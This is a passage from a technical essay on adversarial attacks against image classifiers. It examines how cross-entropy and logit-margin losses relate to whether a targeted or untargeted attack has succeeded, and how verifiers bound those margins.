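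If that reading is correct, then f5 = −ln p_t − ln 2, which is targeted cross-entropy shifted down by 0.69. A constant shift doesn't change the gradient, so the table's 3.58 for f5 would be a result for ordinary targeted cross-entropy, about 3 percent above the margin's 3.47. This is an inference from the formulas in the different versions, and Carlini and Wagner don't state it.

The definition of f1 is harder to work out. The revised paper prints it as 1 minus the cross-entropy on t. Minimising that would raise the cross-entropy and drive the image away from the target, yet f1 succeeds on every instance in the table. In the first version the loss was on the true class, where the minus sign is correct, so the sign was probably left in by mistake when the attacks became targeted. But correcting it gives f1 the same gradient as the corrected f5. The constants differ, which can affect the choice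 of c, but that hardly seems enough to explain the difference between 4.35 for f1 and 3.58 for f5.

The reasons the paper gives for the poor result don't fit targeted cross-entropy either. According to the first version, the loss has no lower bound, so the search can keep improving it by moving ever further from the original image. That is true of ln p_y, which an untargeted attack lowers, but −ln p_t can't go below zero. According to the revised version, the gradient of f1 averages about 2⁻²⁰ (one millionth) near the original image and about one half near the adversarial one, so a value of c large enough to get the search moving is far too large later on. The probability p_t does behave like this, so the explanation suits f4. It doesn't suit −ln p_t, whose gradient with respect to the target logit is −0.999999 when p_t is one millionth.

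Rony and colleagues provide independent evidence that cross-entropy can compete. They removed the weight c altogether. Their attack takes a step of controlled length along the cross-entropy gradient, then places the image on a sphere around the original. If the image already fools the classifier, the sphere shrinks by 5 percent for the next step, and otherwise it grows by 5 percent. The loss supplies the direction, while the predicted class decides the radius. With random targets, 1,000 iterations gave these mean L2 distortions, next to those of Carlini and Wagner's margin attack at full length:

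| Dataset | Cross-entropy, separate radius | Logit margin, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.951 | 1.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.287 | 0.280 |
| ImageNet | 0.844 | 0.96 |

Both attacks succeeded every time. Rony and colleagues ran both attacks on the same networks for every row except ImageNet. The ImageNet figure for the margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's own paper, so that comparison is looser. The attacks differ in search method as well as loss, so the table can't show which loss is better. Still, the results make it hard to argue that cross-entropy is inherently bad at finding small targeted changes.

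### Why the gradient fades

Targeted cross-entropy has a weakness called saturation, which appears late in the search. Its gradient on the target logit is p_t − 1, so it shrinks from −0.5 when p_t is 0.5 to −0.1 at 0.9 and −0.001 at 0.999. The gradient entries for the other classes shrink too, since they add up to 1 − p_t.

The target's probability, p_t, approaches 1 quickly as its logit rises above the others. With only two classes, p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m is the target's lead over its rival. A lead of 6 gives 0.9975, and a lead of 20 leaves the rival with a probability of about two billionths. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits of 50 altered images during a targeted attack on a ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target's lead grew quickly in the first few iterations, then stayed roughly constant while the leading logits drifted down together.

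Untargeted cross-entropy has the reverse problem. Its gradient with respect to the true logit is p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. The magnitude of this gradient is tiny at the start if p_y is close to 1, and it grows as the attack lowers p_y. Rony and colleagues give this as one reason a fixed step size works badly, and they rescale the gradient to unit length before each step.

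PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of one thousandth moves a pixel as far as a gradient of one. Ozbulak and colleagues reply that this helps only until the values become too small for the computer's arithmetic, at about 10⁻⁸ in single precision by their estimate, when the gradient is effectively zero. That's a fair point about the extreme case. But the steps stay the same length until then, so shrinking alone probably doesn't explain why cross-entropy stalls in attacks that use signs, and the direction of the gradient must matter as well.

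### Logit losses for fooling a second model

Saturation does little harm if the attacker only has to fool one network, because that network already predicts t when p_t reaches 0.9. Saturation matters when the same image must also fool a second network whose boundaries between classes lie in different places. A larger lead for t on the first network makes the second more likely to predict t despite those differences.

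Zhao and colleagues drop the softmax and minimise −z_t, the negative of the target's logit. The gradient with respect to z_t stays at −1 however confident the network becomes, so the search can keep raising the logit. They found that adversarial examples made with this loss transfer to other networks much better than those made with cross-entropy. An earlier remedy by Li and colleagues measures the distance to the target in a curved (Poincaré) space, which makes the gradient grow during the search. Zhao and colleagues argue that the steps then become too large and overshoot, and in their test with dissimilar networks, the Poincaré loss did worse than cross-entropy.

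The loss −z_t leaves out the logits of all other classes, so it can improve without changing the prediction. If a change raises ship, the target, from −1.0 to 3.0 and cat from 3.0 to 5.0, the loss falls by 4 but the classifier still predicts cat. Weng and colleagues saw a milder form of this, in which the logits of other classes rose significantly along with the target's. Zhao and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's margin loss transferred consistently worse than the plain logit, even though the margin measures the target's lead directly. Part of the reason may be that the margin loss normally has a cut-off, κ, and provides no gradient once the target leads by κ.

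Weng and colleagues keep cross-entropy but divide all the logits by a constant T before the softmax (T is a temperature, unrelated to the targeted margin). With two classes and the target ahead by 10, ordinary cross-entropy has a gradient of about 0.00005 on the target logit. Dividing by 5 reduces the lead to 2 inside the softmax and raises the gradient to about 0.024, roughly 500 times larger. With more classes, the temperature also changes the gradient's direction, because it spreads the downward push over more rival classes. At a temperature of 20, the logits developed much as they did under the loss −z_t.

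The best temperature may differ between networks, so Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two largest. Once the target class has the largest logit, its rescaled lead over the runner-up is always 1. This keeps its rescaled probability below 0.73, so the gradient can't vanish.

More recent work still treats saturation as a problem particular to targeted attacks. *S⁴ST* (2024) describes the logit loss as the direct solution and the temperature and margin methods as ways to soften cross-entropy. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes a loss that again includes the other classes. One term raises the target while lowering the original class, and another lowers any other label with high confidence.

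## What a cross-entropy value says about the predicted class

One descent step on the logits reduced the targeted loss on the cat photograph from 4.38 to 2.93. With four classes, either value shows that the classifier doesn't predict ship, whereas a loss of 0.6 would show that it does. Between 0.69 and 1.39, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the classifier predicts ship, and this range gets much wider as the number of classes grows.

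### The two thresholds

Write K for the number of classes and L_t = −ln p_t for the targeted cross-entropy.

If L_t is below ln 2, the classifier predicts t. In that case p_t is greater than 1/2, so the other probabilities sum to less than 1/2 and none of them can match p_t.

If L_t is above ln K, the classifier predicts a class other than t. In that case p_t is less than 1/K. The K probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/K. Since p_t is below the average, some other class must have a probability above the average, and therefore above p_t.

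For any p_t between 1/K and 1/2, the predicted class may be t or another class. If the remaining probability is divided equally among the other K − 1 classes, each gets (1 − p_t)/(K − 1), which is less than p_t because p_t > 1/K, so the model predicts t. If almost all of the remainder goes to one other class, the model predicts that class, because the remainder is more than 1/2. The loss depends only on p_t, so it is the same in both cases and no sharper threshold exists.

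An appendix to *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves the ln 2 threshold. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) derive both thresholds for the loss on the true class. They use the same two ways of dividing the remainder to show that the bounds are tight.

| Classes K | t wins for certain below | t loses for certain above | Undecided range of p_t |
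|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | none |
| 4 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 6.908 | 0.001 to 0.5 |

On ImageNet, then, a loss of 6.2 can belong to a success and a loss of 0.70 to a failure.

With two classes, if the model predicts the class with the higher score, the cross-entropy loss determines the prediction except at an exact tie, where the loss is ln 2. If a detector instead answers "authentic" only when that label's probability exceeds some cut-off q, the dividing value for the loss on that label moves from ln 2 to −ln q.

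An attack on a model with many classes can behave for a while almost like a two-class problem. If the true class and the target hold nearly all the probability, the label flips when the loss is very close to 0.693. A target with a probability of 0.45 can fail to be the predicted class only if a single rival holds more than 0.45 of the remaining 0.55, which is over 80 percent of it. The true class is often such a rival early in an attack. At lower target probabilities, a rival can beat the target with a much smaller share of the remaining probability.

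The thresholds also apply to the temperature-scaled loss that some transfer attacks use, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order. They don't apply to a loss with extra terms or class weights. If a program reports its loss in bits (base-2 logarithms), the thresholds are 1 and log₂ K.

### The same thresholds for the true class

The proof requires only that t is the class in the loss, so the same result holds for untargeted cross-entropy, −ln p_y, with t replaced by y and success and failure swapped. The table assumes that the altered image is within the budget.

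| Loss | Targeted attack, −ln p_t | Untargeted attack, −ln p_y |
|---|---|---|
| Below ln 2 | Success: t wins | Failure: y wins |
| ln 2 to ln K | Undecided | Undecided |
| Above ln K | Failure: another class wins, possibly y | Success: some wrong class wins |

Le and colleagues count a tie for the top score as an error, so under their rule an untargeted loss of exactly ln K is a success. If a wrong class had to score strictly higher, a loss of exactly ln K would not be enough to tell whether the attack succeeded, because all K classes might be tied.

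The more classes there are, the lower the true class's probability must fall before an untargeted attacker can tell from the loss alone that the model has misclassified the input. The probability must be below 0.1 with ten classes and below 0.001 with 1,000.

Even when the loss is high enough to show that the prediction is wrong, it doesn't identify the predicted class if there are three or more classes, because it depends only on p_y. Swapping the predicted class's probability with that of another wrong class changes the prediction but not the loss. An untargeted loss of 5 on the cat photograph shows that the classifier no longer predicts cat, but the prediction could equally be dog, truck or ship.

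Similarly, a targeted loss above ln K means that t is not the predicted class, but it does not show whether the model still predicts the original class or has switched to a wrong class other than t.

### A lower loss that fails

Suppose an attacker wants the cat photograph to come out as truck, and the search visits two altered images, A and B, with these (invented) outputs:

| | cat (true) | dog | truck (target) | ship | Targeted loss | Prediction |
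|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.868 | dog |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.204 | truck |

A fails even though its loss is lower than B's. Both values are in the four-class band, where the outcome depends on how the classifier divides the rest of the probability among the other three classes. At A, dog gets most of it and is the predicted class, while at B the three classes share it almost evenly, so the target class is predicted with a probability of 0.30.

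In a search that minimises targeted cross-entropy, moving from B to A counts as progress. A program that runs several searches and keeps only the image with the lowest loss would discard B and report a failure. If A and B were the only images within the budget, a perfect optimiser would return A.

Adding the untargeted loss doesn't settle whether truck is the predicted class. The untargeted loss is 2.996 at A and 1.609 at B, both above ln 4, so both images are certain untargeted successes. The two losses together determine the probabilities of cat and truck, which leaves 0.53 for dog and ship at A and 0.50 at B. In both cases, truck would lose if one of those classes held the whole remainder and win if they shared it equally.

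The reversal also occurs in trained networks. Le and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with eight other models. For each pair, they found an unaltered image that one model misclassified despite having a lower cross-entropy on the true class than the model that classified it correctly. They picked these images to show the effect, so we can't infer from them how common it is.

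### When the best possible loss is still a miss

Every misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the total cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the number of mistakes. A defender who trains a network to lower cross-entropy therefore limits how many mistakes it can make. An untargeted attacker tries to increase cross-entropy, which raises the upper bound but need not produce any mistakes.

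In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that an attack that maximises cross-entropy can return a correctly classified image even when it finds the true maximum and the budget contains a misclassified image. They add that the loss can be arbitrarily large in such a case. This is true only if the number of classes, K, can grow, because a loss above ln K guarantees a misclassification.

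They illustrate the argument with two lists of class probabilities, the true class coming first. In one, every class has a probability near 1/K and the true class is slightly ahead. In the other, two classes share everything and the true class is slightly behind. With K = 10 and a lead or deficit set by ε = 0.01, the lists are:

- nearly flat: 0.11, 0.09, and 0.10 for each of the other eight classes. The prediction is correct and the loss is 2.207.
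- split in two: 0.49, 0.51, and 0 for the other eight. The prediction is wrong and the loss is 0.713.

An attacker who picks the list with the highest loss picks the flat one, which is still classified correctly, and misses the one that is misclassified. As ε shrinks, the flat list's loss approaches 2.303 and the other's approaches 0.693. These are the two ends of the undecided band, where the loss alone doesn't determine whether the prediction is correct, so no pair of ten-class lists can have a correct prediction whose loss exceeds that of a wrong one by more than the width of this band.

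Robey and colleagues call these lists logit vectors, but their loss formula uses the entries as probabilities. The example also works if the entries are logits and go through a softmax. The losses then become 2.293 and 1.935, and the flat list still has the higher loss.

Lists of numbers leave open whether a classifier with an ordinary perturbation budget could produce this situation. Robey and colleagues therefore give a second example, a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose logits are

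z_1 = −x_2, z_2 = −x_1, z_3 = x_1

The true class is 1, the input starts at (0, −1), and the budget is an L2 distance of 0.8. The starting logits are 1, 0 and 0, so the classifier labels the original input correctly, as the example requires.

If the change is (a, b), the logits become 1 − b, −a and a, and the loss is ln(1 + (e^a + e^−a) · e^(b−1)). Increasing b lowers the true class's logit. A nonzero a raises one wrong class's logit and lowers the other's, which adds only a little to the sum of their exponentials. For any given a, the attacker maximizes the loss by making b as large as the budget allows, which is √(0.64 − a²).

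Robey and colleagues then read the best value of a off a plot as zero, which a short calculation confirms. Along the edge of the budget, the logarithm of the part to be maximised has slope tanh a − a/√(0.64 − a²). For positive a, tanh a is less than a and the fraction is at least 1.25a, so the slope is negative. By symmetry, negative values of a are no better.

| Input | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Loss | Prediction |
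|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 1 (correct) |
| Highest cross-entropy, (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.379 | 0.970 | 1 (correct) |
| Highest lead of class 3 over class 1, (0.566, −0.434) | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 0.399 | 0.920 | 3 (wrong) |

The last row comes from maximising the lead of one wrong class at a time, as in the attack that Robey and colleagues propose. This leaves the true class with a higher probability than the cross-entropy attack does, but still produces the error. The cross-entropy attack uses its whole budget to lower the probability of class 1 and ends with two wrong classes tied at 0.310, although the attacker needed only one of them to overtake class 1.

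The same result holds for any budget between 1/√2 (about 0.707) and 1, including 0.8. The nearest error is at a distance of 1/√2, so an error exists within each of these budgets. The calculation for the highest cross-entropy is the same for any budget up to 1, so the point with the highest cross-entropy is still not an error.

One line of the printed example multiplies the classifier's matrix by (0, 0.2) instead of (0, −0.2), although the line before gives the right point and the resulting logits are also right. The printed input would give class 1 a logit of −0.2, so the failed attack would cause a misclassification. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reprints the example with the same sign error.

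### Consistency

Tramèr and colleagues call the property that cross-entropy lacks here *consistency*. They want higher values of an attack's loss to give strictly stronger attacks, and they warn against losses for which even an all-powerful optimiser might return a failed attack. They treat this as a separate and deeper problem than a loss that is hard to optimise. More steps or a better search method can help when a loss is hard to optimise, but not when its maximum is a failed attack. They list the issue under five of the thirteen defences they broke.

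By that definition, cross-entropy is consistent when there are two classes and inconsistent when there are more. Tramèr and colleagues still describe it as the typical starting point for building an attack's loss. The inconsistency has limited effect in practice because it is confined to losses between ln 2 and ln K. If any image within the budget has an untargeted loss above ln K, the image with the highest loss is certainly misclassified. If any has a targeted loss below ln 2, the image with the lowest loss is certainly a targeted success.

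An attack on an undefended network can usually move the cross-entropy out of the band, so the choice of loss should rarely change the result. If the network was trained to resist attacks, the search is more likely to end inside the band, so evaluators have the most reason to worry about missed errors on these networks. The examples prove that an attack can miss an error, but they don't measure how often this happens.

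### Testing seven objectives against the label

Carlini and Wagner require each of their seven objectives f to be zero or below if and only if the classifier predicts t. They say they added constants to some of the formulas only to meet this requirement. The sign of an objective that meets it would be a complete test for success. The table checks each formula, as printed in the revised paper, using outputs A and B from above.

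| Objective | Zero or below exactly when | At A (truck loses) | At B (truck wins) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | p_t ≤ 0.368 | positive | negative | fails |
| f2 | no other probability exceeds p_t | positive | zero | holds, up to ties |
| f3 | no other probability exceeds p_t | positive | negative | holds, up to ties |
| f4 | p_t ≥ 0.5 | positive | positive | sufficient, not necessary |
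| f5 | never defined | none | none | fails |
| f6 | no other logit exceeds z_t | positive | zero | holds, up to ties |
| f7 | no other logit exceeds z_t | positive | negative | holds, up to ties |

The four that hold, f2, f3, f6 and f7, all compare t with its strongest rival. The smoothed versions, f3 and f7, apply the function ln(1 + e^u) to the rival's lead u and subtract ln 2, so they equal zero exactly when u is zero. All four are zero at a tie, so a tie counts as a success. A stricter test can require f3 or f7 to be below zero. This doesn't work for f2 or f6, which are never negative and equal zero for both a tie and a clear win.

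f4 works as a guarantee and fails as a test. It reaches zero only when the target has half the probability, so a program that relied on it would reject B.

f1 gets A and B right by accident. It equals 1 minus the targeted cross-entropy, so it is negative when the target is improbable. For the unaltered cat photograph with ship as the target it is −3.38, which would count as a success before the attack had begun. For an image the classifier labels ship with a probability of 0.99, it is 0.99, a failure.

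Reversing the sign gives the loss minus 1, which gets both A and B wrong. With more than two classes, no other constant works either. The constant would have to be at least ln K to accept every success, since successes occur at every loss up to ln K, but no more than ln 2 to reject every failure.

With its likely correction, −log(2p_t), f5 is zero or negative exactly when p_t is at least one half. As a test, it is then equivalent to f4 and to checking whether the targeted cross-entropy is at most ln 2.

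Carlini has since reused the passage as a find-the-bug exercise for language models. *Initial Query* (2024), a page on his website, repeats the requirement and the formulas, including the faulty versions of f1 and f5.

This does not invalidate the comparison of the seven objectives, as long as the program that ran it judged success by the predicted label. But only four of the seven formulas give a correct test when their sign is used to decide whether an attack succeeded.

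### A batch average hides individual failures

The thresholds apply to individual images, but attack programs process images in batches and often print only the average loss for the batch. If nine of ten images have a target probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.01, the losses are 0.010 for each of the nine and 4.605 for the tenth. The average is 0.47, which is below ln 2 even though the attack on the tenth image failed.

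The average cross-entropy can also be high when most of the images are classified correctly. Carlini and Wagner report that their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average loss of 1.2 on validation images and classified 80 percent of them correctly. On its training images, the average loss was 0.05 and it classified 98 percent correctly.

A low average cross-entropy gives a weak guarantee about how many targeted attacks succeeded. Each failed attack contributes at least ln 2 and no image contributes less than zero, so the share of failures is at most the average divided by ln 2. An average of 0.05 allows at most 7.2 percent failures, while up to six of the attacks on the ten images above could have failed. An average above ln 2 gives no guarantee. The average would have to be below 0.069, a tenth of ln 2, to prove on its own that all ten attacks succeeded.

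*On the Separability of Classes with the Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (2019) gets a more informative estimate by assuming a family of distributions for the individual losses. In the simplest case, an average loss of L implies that the expected share of correct predictions is at least 1 − exp(−ln 2 / L). For an average of 0.47, that is 77 percent. The estimate depends on the assumed distribution and doesn't identify which images are the failures.

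Comparing two attacks by their average loss is also unreliable, because the attack with the lower average can succeed on fewer images. Suppose one attack reaches its target on 90 of 100 images with a loss of 0.05 each and fails on the other ten with a loss of 2 each. Its average loss is 0.245, about half that of an attack that succeeds on all 100 images with a loss of 0.5 each.

Le and colleagues prove that almost every loss has this defect when used to rank classifiers. An average loss ranks every pair of classifiers by error rate on every data set only if the loss takes one fixed value for correct answers to a given class and a higher fixed value for wrong ones, with the same increase for every class. Such a loss is the error count, apart from a change of scale and a constant for each class. Margins also fail this requirement. The sign of a margin can show whether a single image is classified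 correctly, but an average mixes small margins on correct answers with large ones on wrong answers.

The theorem also covers worst-case losses under an attack budget. On CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues compared classifiers by accuracy and by cross-entropy under attack. One of the eight comparison models had both higher accuracy and higher loss than the reference model.

### Captions and other sequences

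Some models produce a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of a single label. A captioning model, for example, chooses each token from a vocabulary, given the image and the tokens so far. In a targeted attack on such a model, the target is a whole caption. The usual loss is the sum of −ln p over the target tokens, where p is each token's probability given the image and the earlier target tokens. This sum equals −ln of the whole caption's probability.

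If the summed loss is below ln 2, greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every position, produces the target. No token's loss can be negative, so each must be below ln 2, which means each target token has a probability above one half given the target tokens before it. Greedy decoding therefore picks the first target token, then the second, and so on through the marker that ends the caption. If the model samples its tokens at random, the same loss guarantees only that it produces the target with probability above one half.

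Many programs divide the sum by the number of tokens, but an average below ln 2, unlike a sum below ln 2, doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding will produce the target caption. Suppose the target caption for the cat photograph is "a truck parked on a street", which is seven tokens with the end marker. The model gives "truck" a probability of 0.10 and "cat" 0.85, and it gives each of the other six target tokens 0.95. The sum is 2.61 and the average is 0.37, well below ln 2. Greedy decoding still chooses "cat" instead of "truck", the word the attacker cared about.

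The other losses in that average also don't show how the caption will continue, even if they are low. The program computed the probability of "parked" assuming that "a truck" came before it, but the model actually wrote "a cat".

For seven tokens, the average loss would have to be below 0.099 to guarantee the target. Requiring only that every token's loss be below ln 2 is less demanding and also guarantees the target. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sum must exceed 75.7 to prove that greedy decoding will miss the target. A sum between 0.693 and 75.7 is inconclusive, so the attacker has to decode the caption and compare it with the target.

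## Why an untargeted margin cannot confirm a targeted attack

Part of cross-entropy's range leaves the prediction undecided because the loss depends on the probability of a single class. A margin is the difference between two logits, so its sign always shows which of the two is higher. Papers use the word "margin" for at least three such differences:

- untargeted margin: U = (max over k ≠ y of z_k) − z_y
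- pairwise margin: P = z_t − z_y
- targeted margin: T = z_t − (max over k ≠ t of z_k)

U is positive when some wrong class outscores the true class. P is positive when the target outscores the true class. T is positive when the target outscores every other class. With ties excluded, a targeted attack therefore succeeds exactly when T is positive and the perturbation is within the budget.

### The implications run one way

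For any set of logits, T ≤ P ≤ U. The true class y is one of the classes other than t, so the highest logit among those classes is at least z_y. Subtracting it from z_t therefore gives T ≤ z_t − z_y = P. Likewise, t is one of the classes other than y, so the highest logit among those is at least z_t, and subtracting z_y gives P ≤ U. A positive T therefore implies a positive P, which implies a positive U.

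With only two classes, the three margins are equal. With more, neither implication can be reversed. The search for ship ended with logits of 2.0 for cat, 2.6 for dog, 0.9 for truck and 0.4 for ship. U is 0.6 and P is −1.6, so a positive U doesn't make P positive.

Output A from the search for truck, the image that had the lower loss but failed, has a positive P and a negative T. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so U at A is ln(0.50/0.05). The same calculation gives the other entries.

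| | U | P | T | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.303 | 2.128 | −0.174 | dog |
| B | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.182 | truck |

A has a much higher U and P but still misses its target. Choosing the image with the higher U or P would therefore be the same mistake as choosing the one with the lower loss.

U and P are more informative together than alone. If U is larger than P, some other wrong class outscores the target, as at A. If the two are equal and positive, as at B, the target has the highest logit, possibly tied with another wrong class.

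A large U is no better evidence that a targeted attack has succeeded than a small one. Consider a classifier whose logits are 0 for cat, −0.5 for ship, −1 for truck and −0.5 + wδ for dog, where δ is the change to one pixel and w is a fixed weight. It labels the unaltered picture as cat. With a budget of 0.1, an attack that maximises U sets δ to 0.1 and reaches U = 0.1w − 0.5. This is 9.5 when w is 100 and 99.5 when w is 1,000, and it grows without limit as w increases. Truck's logit remains the lowest throughout, and once dog's logit exceeds cat's, each further unit of U lowers truck's T by one unit.

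P has a similar weakness. If truck's logit stays one below dog's, both can exceed cat's by any amount, and the classifier will never predict truck.

### Signs and letters

Papers subtract the logits in different orders. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) defines U and P as above, so a positive value of either means the attack has produced an error. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the best wrong logit from the true one, so the value is negative on an error. Notation also varies, and y can mean the true class in one paper and any other class in another.

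Running a program on an unaltered image that the classifier gets right is a quick way to check the program's sign convention. U, P and T are all negative for such an image, so a program that prints a positive margin uses the opposite sign.

### What a proof about U rules out

A failed attack does not show that a better search would also fail. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found only images that the network still labelled eight, but an exhaustive search within the same budget of 0.1 found an image that the network labelled two.

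A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every image within the budget. If it proves that U is at most 0 for all of them, then T is also at most 0, and no targeted attack can succeed, whatever its target. The only exception is a tie between the target and the true class, which U = 0 allows. A tie is a failure under the strict test, but torch.argmax might return the target. The condition that Gowal and colleagues verify permits such a tie, while many other verifiers require the true class to stay strictly ahead.

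If a verifier finds a single image within the perturbation budget where U is above 0, the classifier isn't robust within that budget. But with more than two classes, this doesn't show whether an attack can produce a given target label. Even if U is positive throughout a region of images, the classifier might label all of them dog when the target is another class.

### Bounding one rival at a time

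U is the largest of K − 1 logit differences, one for each wrong class, and verifiers usually bound these differences separately. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) fixes one target label at a time, which can greatly reduce the space the verifier has to search. If the verifier finds an adversarial example for one label, it has disproved robustness and can skip the remaining labels.

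The simplest way to obtain a bound is interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues study. It replaces each number in the network by an interval that must contain it. A small invented network shows the steps. It has two pixels, both 0.5 in the original, and one hidden value

h = ReLU(5x_1 + 5x_2 − 3.5)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. The logits are 2h + 1 for cat, 2h for dog and h + 1 for truck. The original image gives h = 1.5 and logits of 4, 3 and 2.5.

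With an L∞ budget of 0.1, each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The midpoint of a weighted sum of intervals is the weighted sum of their midpoints, here 1.5. Its half-width is the sum of their half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, here 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. So h lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and ReLU leaves it unchanged because the whole interval is positive. Cat's logit lies between 2 and 6, dog's between 1 and 5, and truck's between 1.5 and 3.5.

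These intervals don't prove that the prediction will stay the same. Dog's logit can reach 5 and cat's can drop to 2, so the upper bound on dog minus cat is 3. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, includes the theorem behind this kind of test: the prediction cannot change if the true class's lowest possible logit exceeds every other class's highest. Cat is the true class here, and its lowest logit is below dog's highest, so the theorem does not apply.

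But dog reaches 5 only when h is 2.5, and cat drops to 2 only when h is 0.5, so no image does both. Subtracting the two formulas before inserting the interval avoids this problem. Dog minus cat is 2h − (2h + 1) = −1 for every image, and truck minus cat is −h, which is at most −0.5. The larger of these bounds, −0.5, is an upper bound on U, so no allowed image is classified as dog or truck. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the last layer of the network with the difference to be bounded.

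For training, they also build a list of "worst-case logits", with the true class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. In the small network, the separate intervals give 2 for cat (the true class), 5 for dog and 3.5 for truck. No allowed image produces this list, so its highest entry, dog, doesn't show which label an attacker could reach.

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds in deeper networks by keeping track of how values depend on the pixels. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, enclose each neuron's output between two straight lines. If a ReLU neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3, its output lies above the line z and below the line 0.75(z + 1). Substituting such lines from the last layer back to the first leaves a linear function of the pixels that is never above the true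 value of z_y − z_t. Under an L∞ budget, the minimum of that function is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the sizes of its coefficients. A positive minimum proves that P is negative everywhere within the budget. (They bound z_y − z_t where Gowal's group bounds the reverse, so one method needs a positive number and the other a negative one.)

Zhang and colleagues use a binary search to find the largest budget at which they can certify that y stays ahead of a given target. Their guarantee against any error is the smallest of these budgets over all targets, just as d_any = min d_t for attacks. Their main results use random targets. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, the average certified L∞ budget over 100 images was 0.00169, 26 percent more than an earlier method achieved. Because this average is for random targets, the average budget certified against every wrong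 label can't be larger and is probably smaller.

A bound that fails to exclude a target doesn't show that an attack can reach it. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that even the tightest relaxation that treats neurons one by one usually certifies a budget 1.5 to 5 times smaller than an exact method would. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives only two verdicts, "robust" if the lower bound on z_y − z_j is positive and "unknown" otherwise. Its protocol lets a network's owner and an image's owner compute the bound without revealing the weights or the image to each other. Each query covers one rival class j, so excluding every error on a ten-class model takes nine queries. The paper also warns that rounding errors can flip the sign of a bound close to zero.

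### Proofs about a single target

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) introduces "targeted robustness", a guarantee that the classifier never assigns a chosen label anywhere in a region, even if it makes other mistakes there. Its example is a car that reads traffic lights, where mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable but mistaking green for red is not. In terms of margins, the guarantee is that T never becomes positive for the chosen label in that region.

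Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, use nearly the same name for a condition on P. In their example, the closest wrong label for a stop sign is "No Passing", a fairly harmless error, while "60 kph" would be catastrophic. They select the pixels that matter most for the change from "Stop" to "60 kph", let only those pixels change, and prove that the lowest possible logit for "Stop" exceeds the highest possible logit for "60 kph".

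This excludes "60 kph", but it doesn't guarantee that the original classification persists, although Wang and colleagues say it does. If the logits are 2 for "Stop", 0 for "60 kph" and 3 for "No Passing", P is −2, which meets their condition, yet the classifier answers "No Passing". They mention an optional requirement that the target's highest possible logit exceed that of every remaining class. The guarantee would then hold, because every other class would stay below "Stop", but their evaluation doesn't include this requirement.

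A defender can also exclude a target without keeping P negative. Some class must outscore the target on each image, but it can be a different class from one image to the next. Suppose a one-pixel classifier has logits of x for cat, −x for dog and −0.1 for truck, and the budget lets x vary from −0.4 to 0.8 around an original value of 0.2. Truck outscores cat when x is −0.4 and outscores dog when x is 0.8, so a verifier that compares truck with only one of those classes over the whole range fails. But truck never wins, because the higher of x and −x is never below 0. The verifier can prove this by splitting the range at zero and comparing truck with dog on the negative side and with cat on the positive side.

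To prove success over a region, an attacker must show that T is positive throughout it, which requires a positive lower bound on z_t − z_j for every class j other than t. The smallest of these K − 1 bounds is a lower bound on T. Bounding the difference from the true class alone would establish only P. At A, truck is ahead of cat and ship but not of dog.

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) carry out such proofs in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*. They run an ordinary attack many times, fit a box around the adversarial images it finds, and use a verifier to compute the K − 1 bounds. If the smallest bound isn't positive, they use the verifier's linear function to shrink the box where that helps most, and try again. On a CIFAR-10 network, they took around two minutes to find a box containing about 10^573 images, all certified adversarial.

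For a single finished image none of this is necessary, because one run of the classifier gives all the logits and therefore T.

### From cross-entropy to a margin

An evaluator who has only the targeted cross-entropy L can still place T within a range. The target's probability is e^(−L), which leaves 1 − e^(−L) for the other classes. The strongest rival holds at most all of that remainder and at least an equal share of it, the remainder divided by K − 1. Since T is the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the strongest rival's,

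−ln(e^L − 1) ≤ T ≤ ln(K − 1) − ln(e^L − 1)

The lower end crosses zero at L = ln 2 and the upper end at L = ln K, the two thresholds for cross-entropy.

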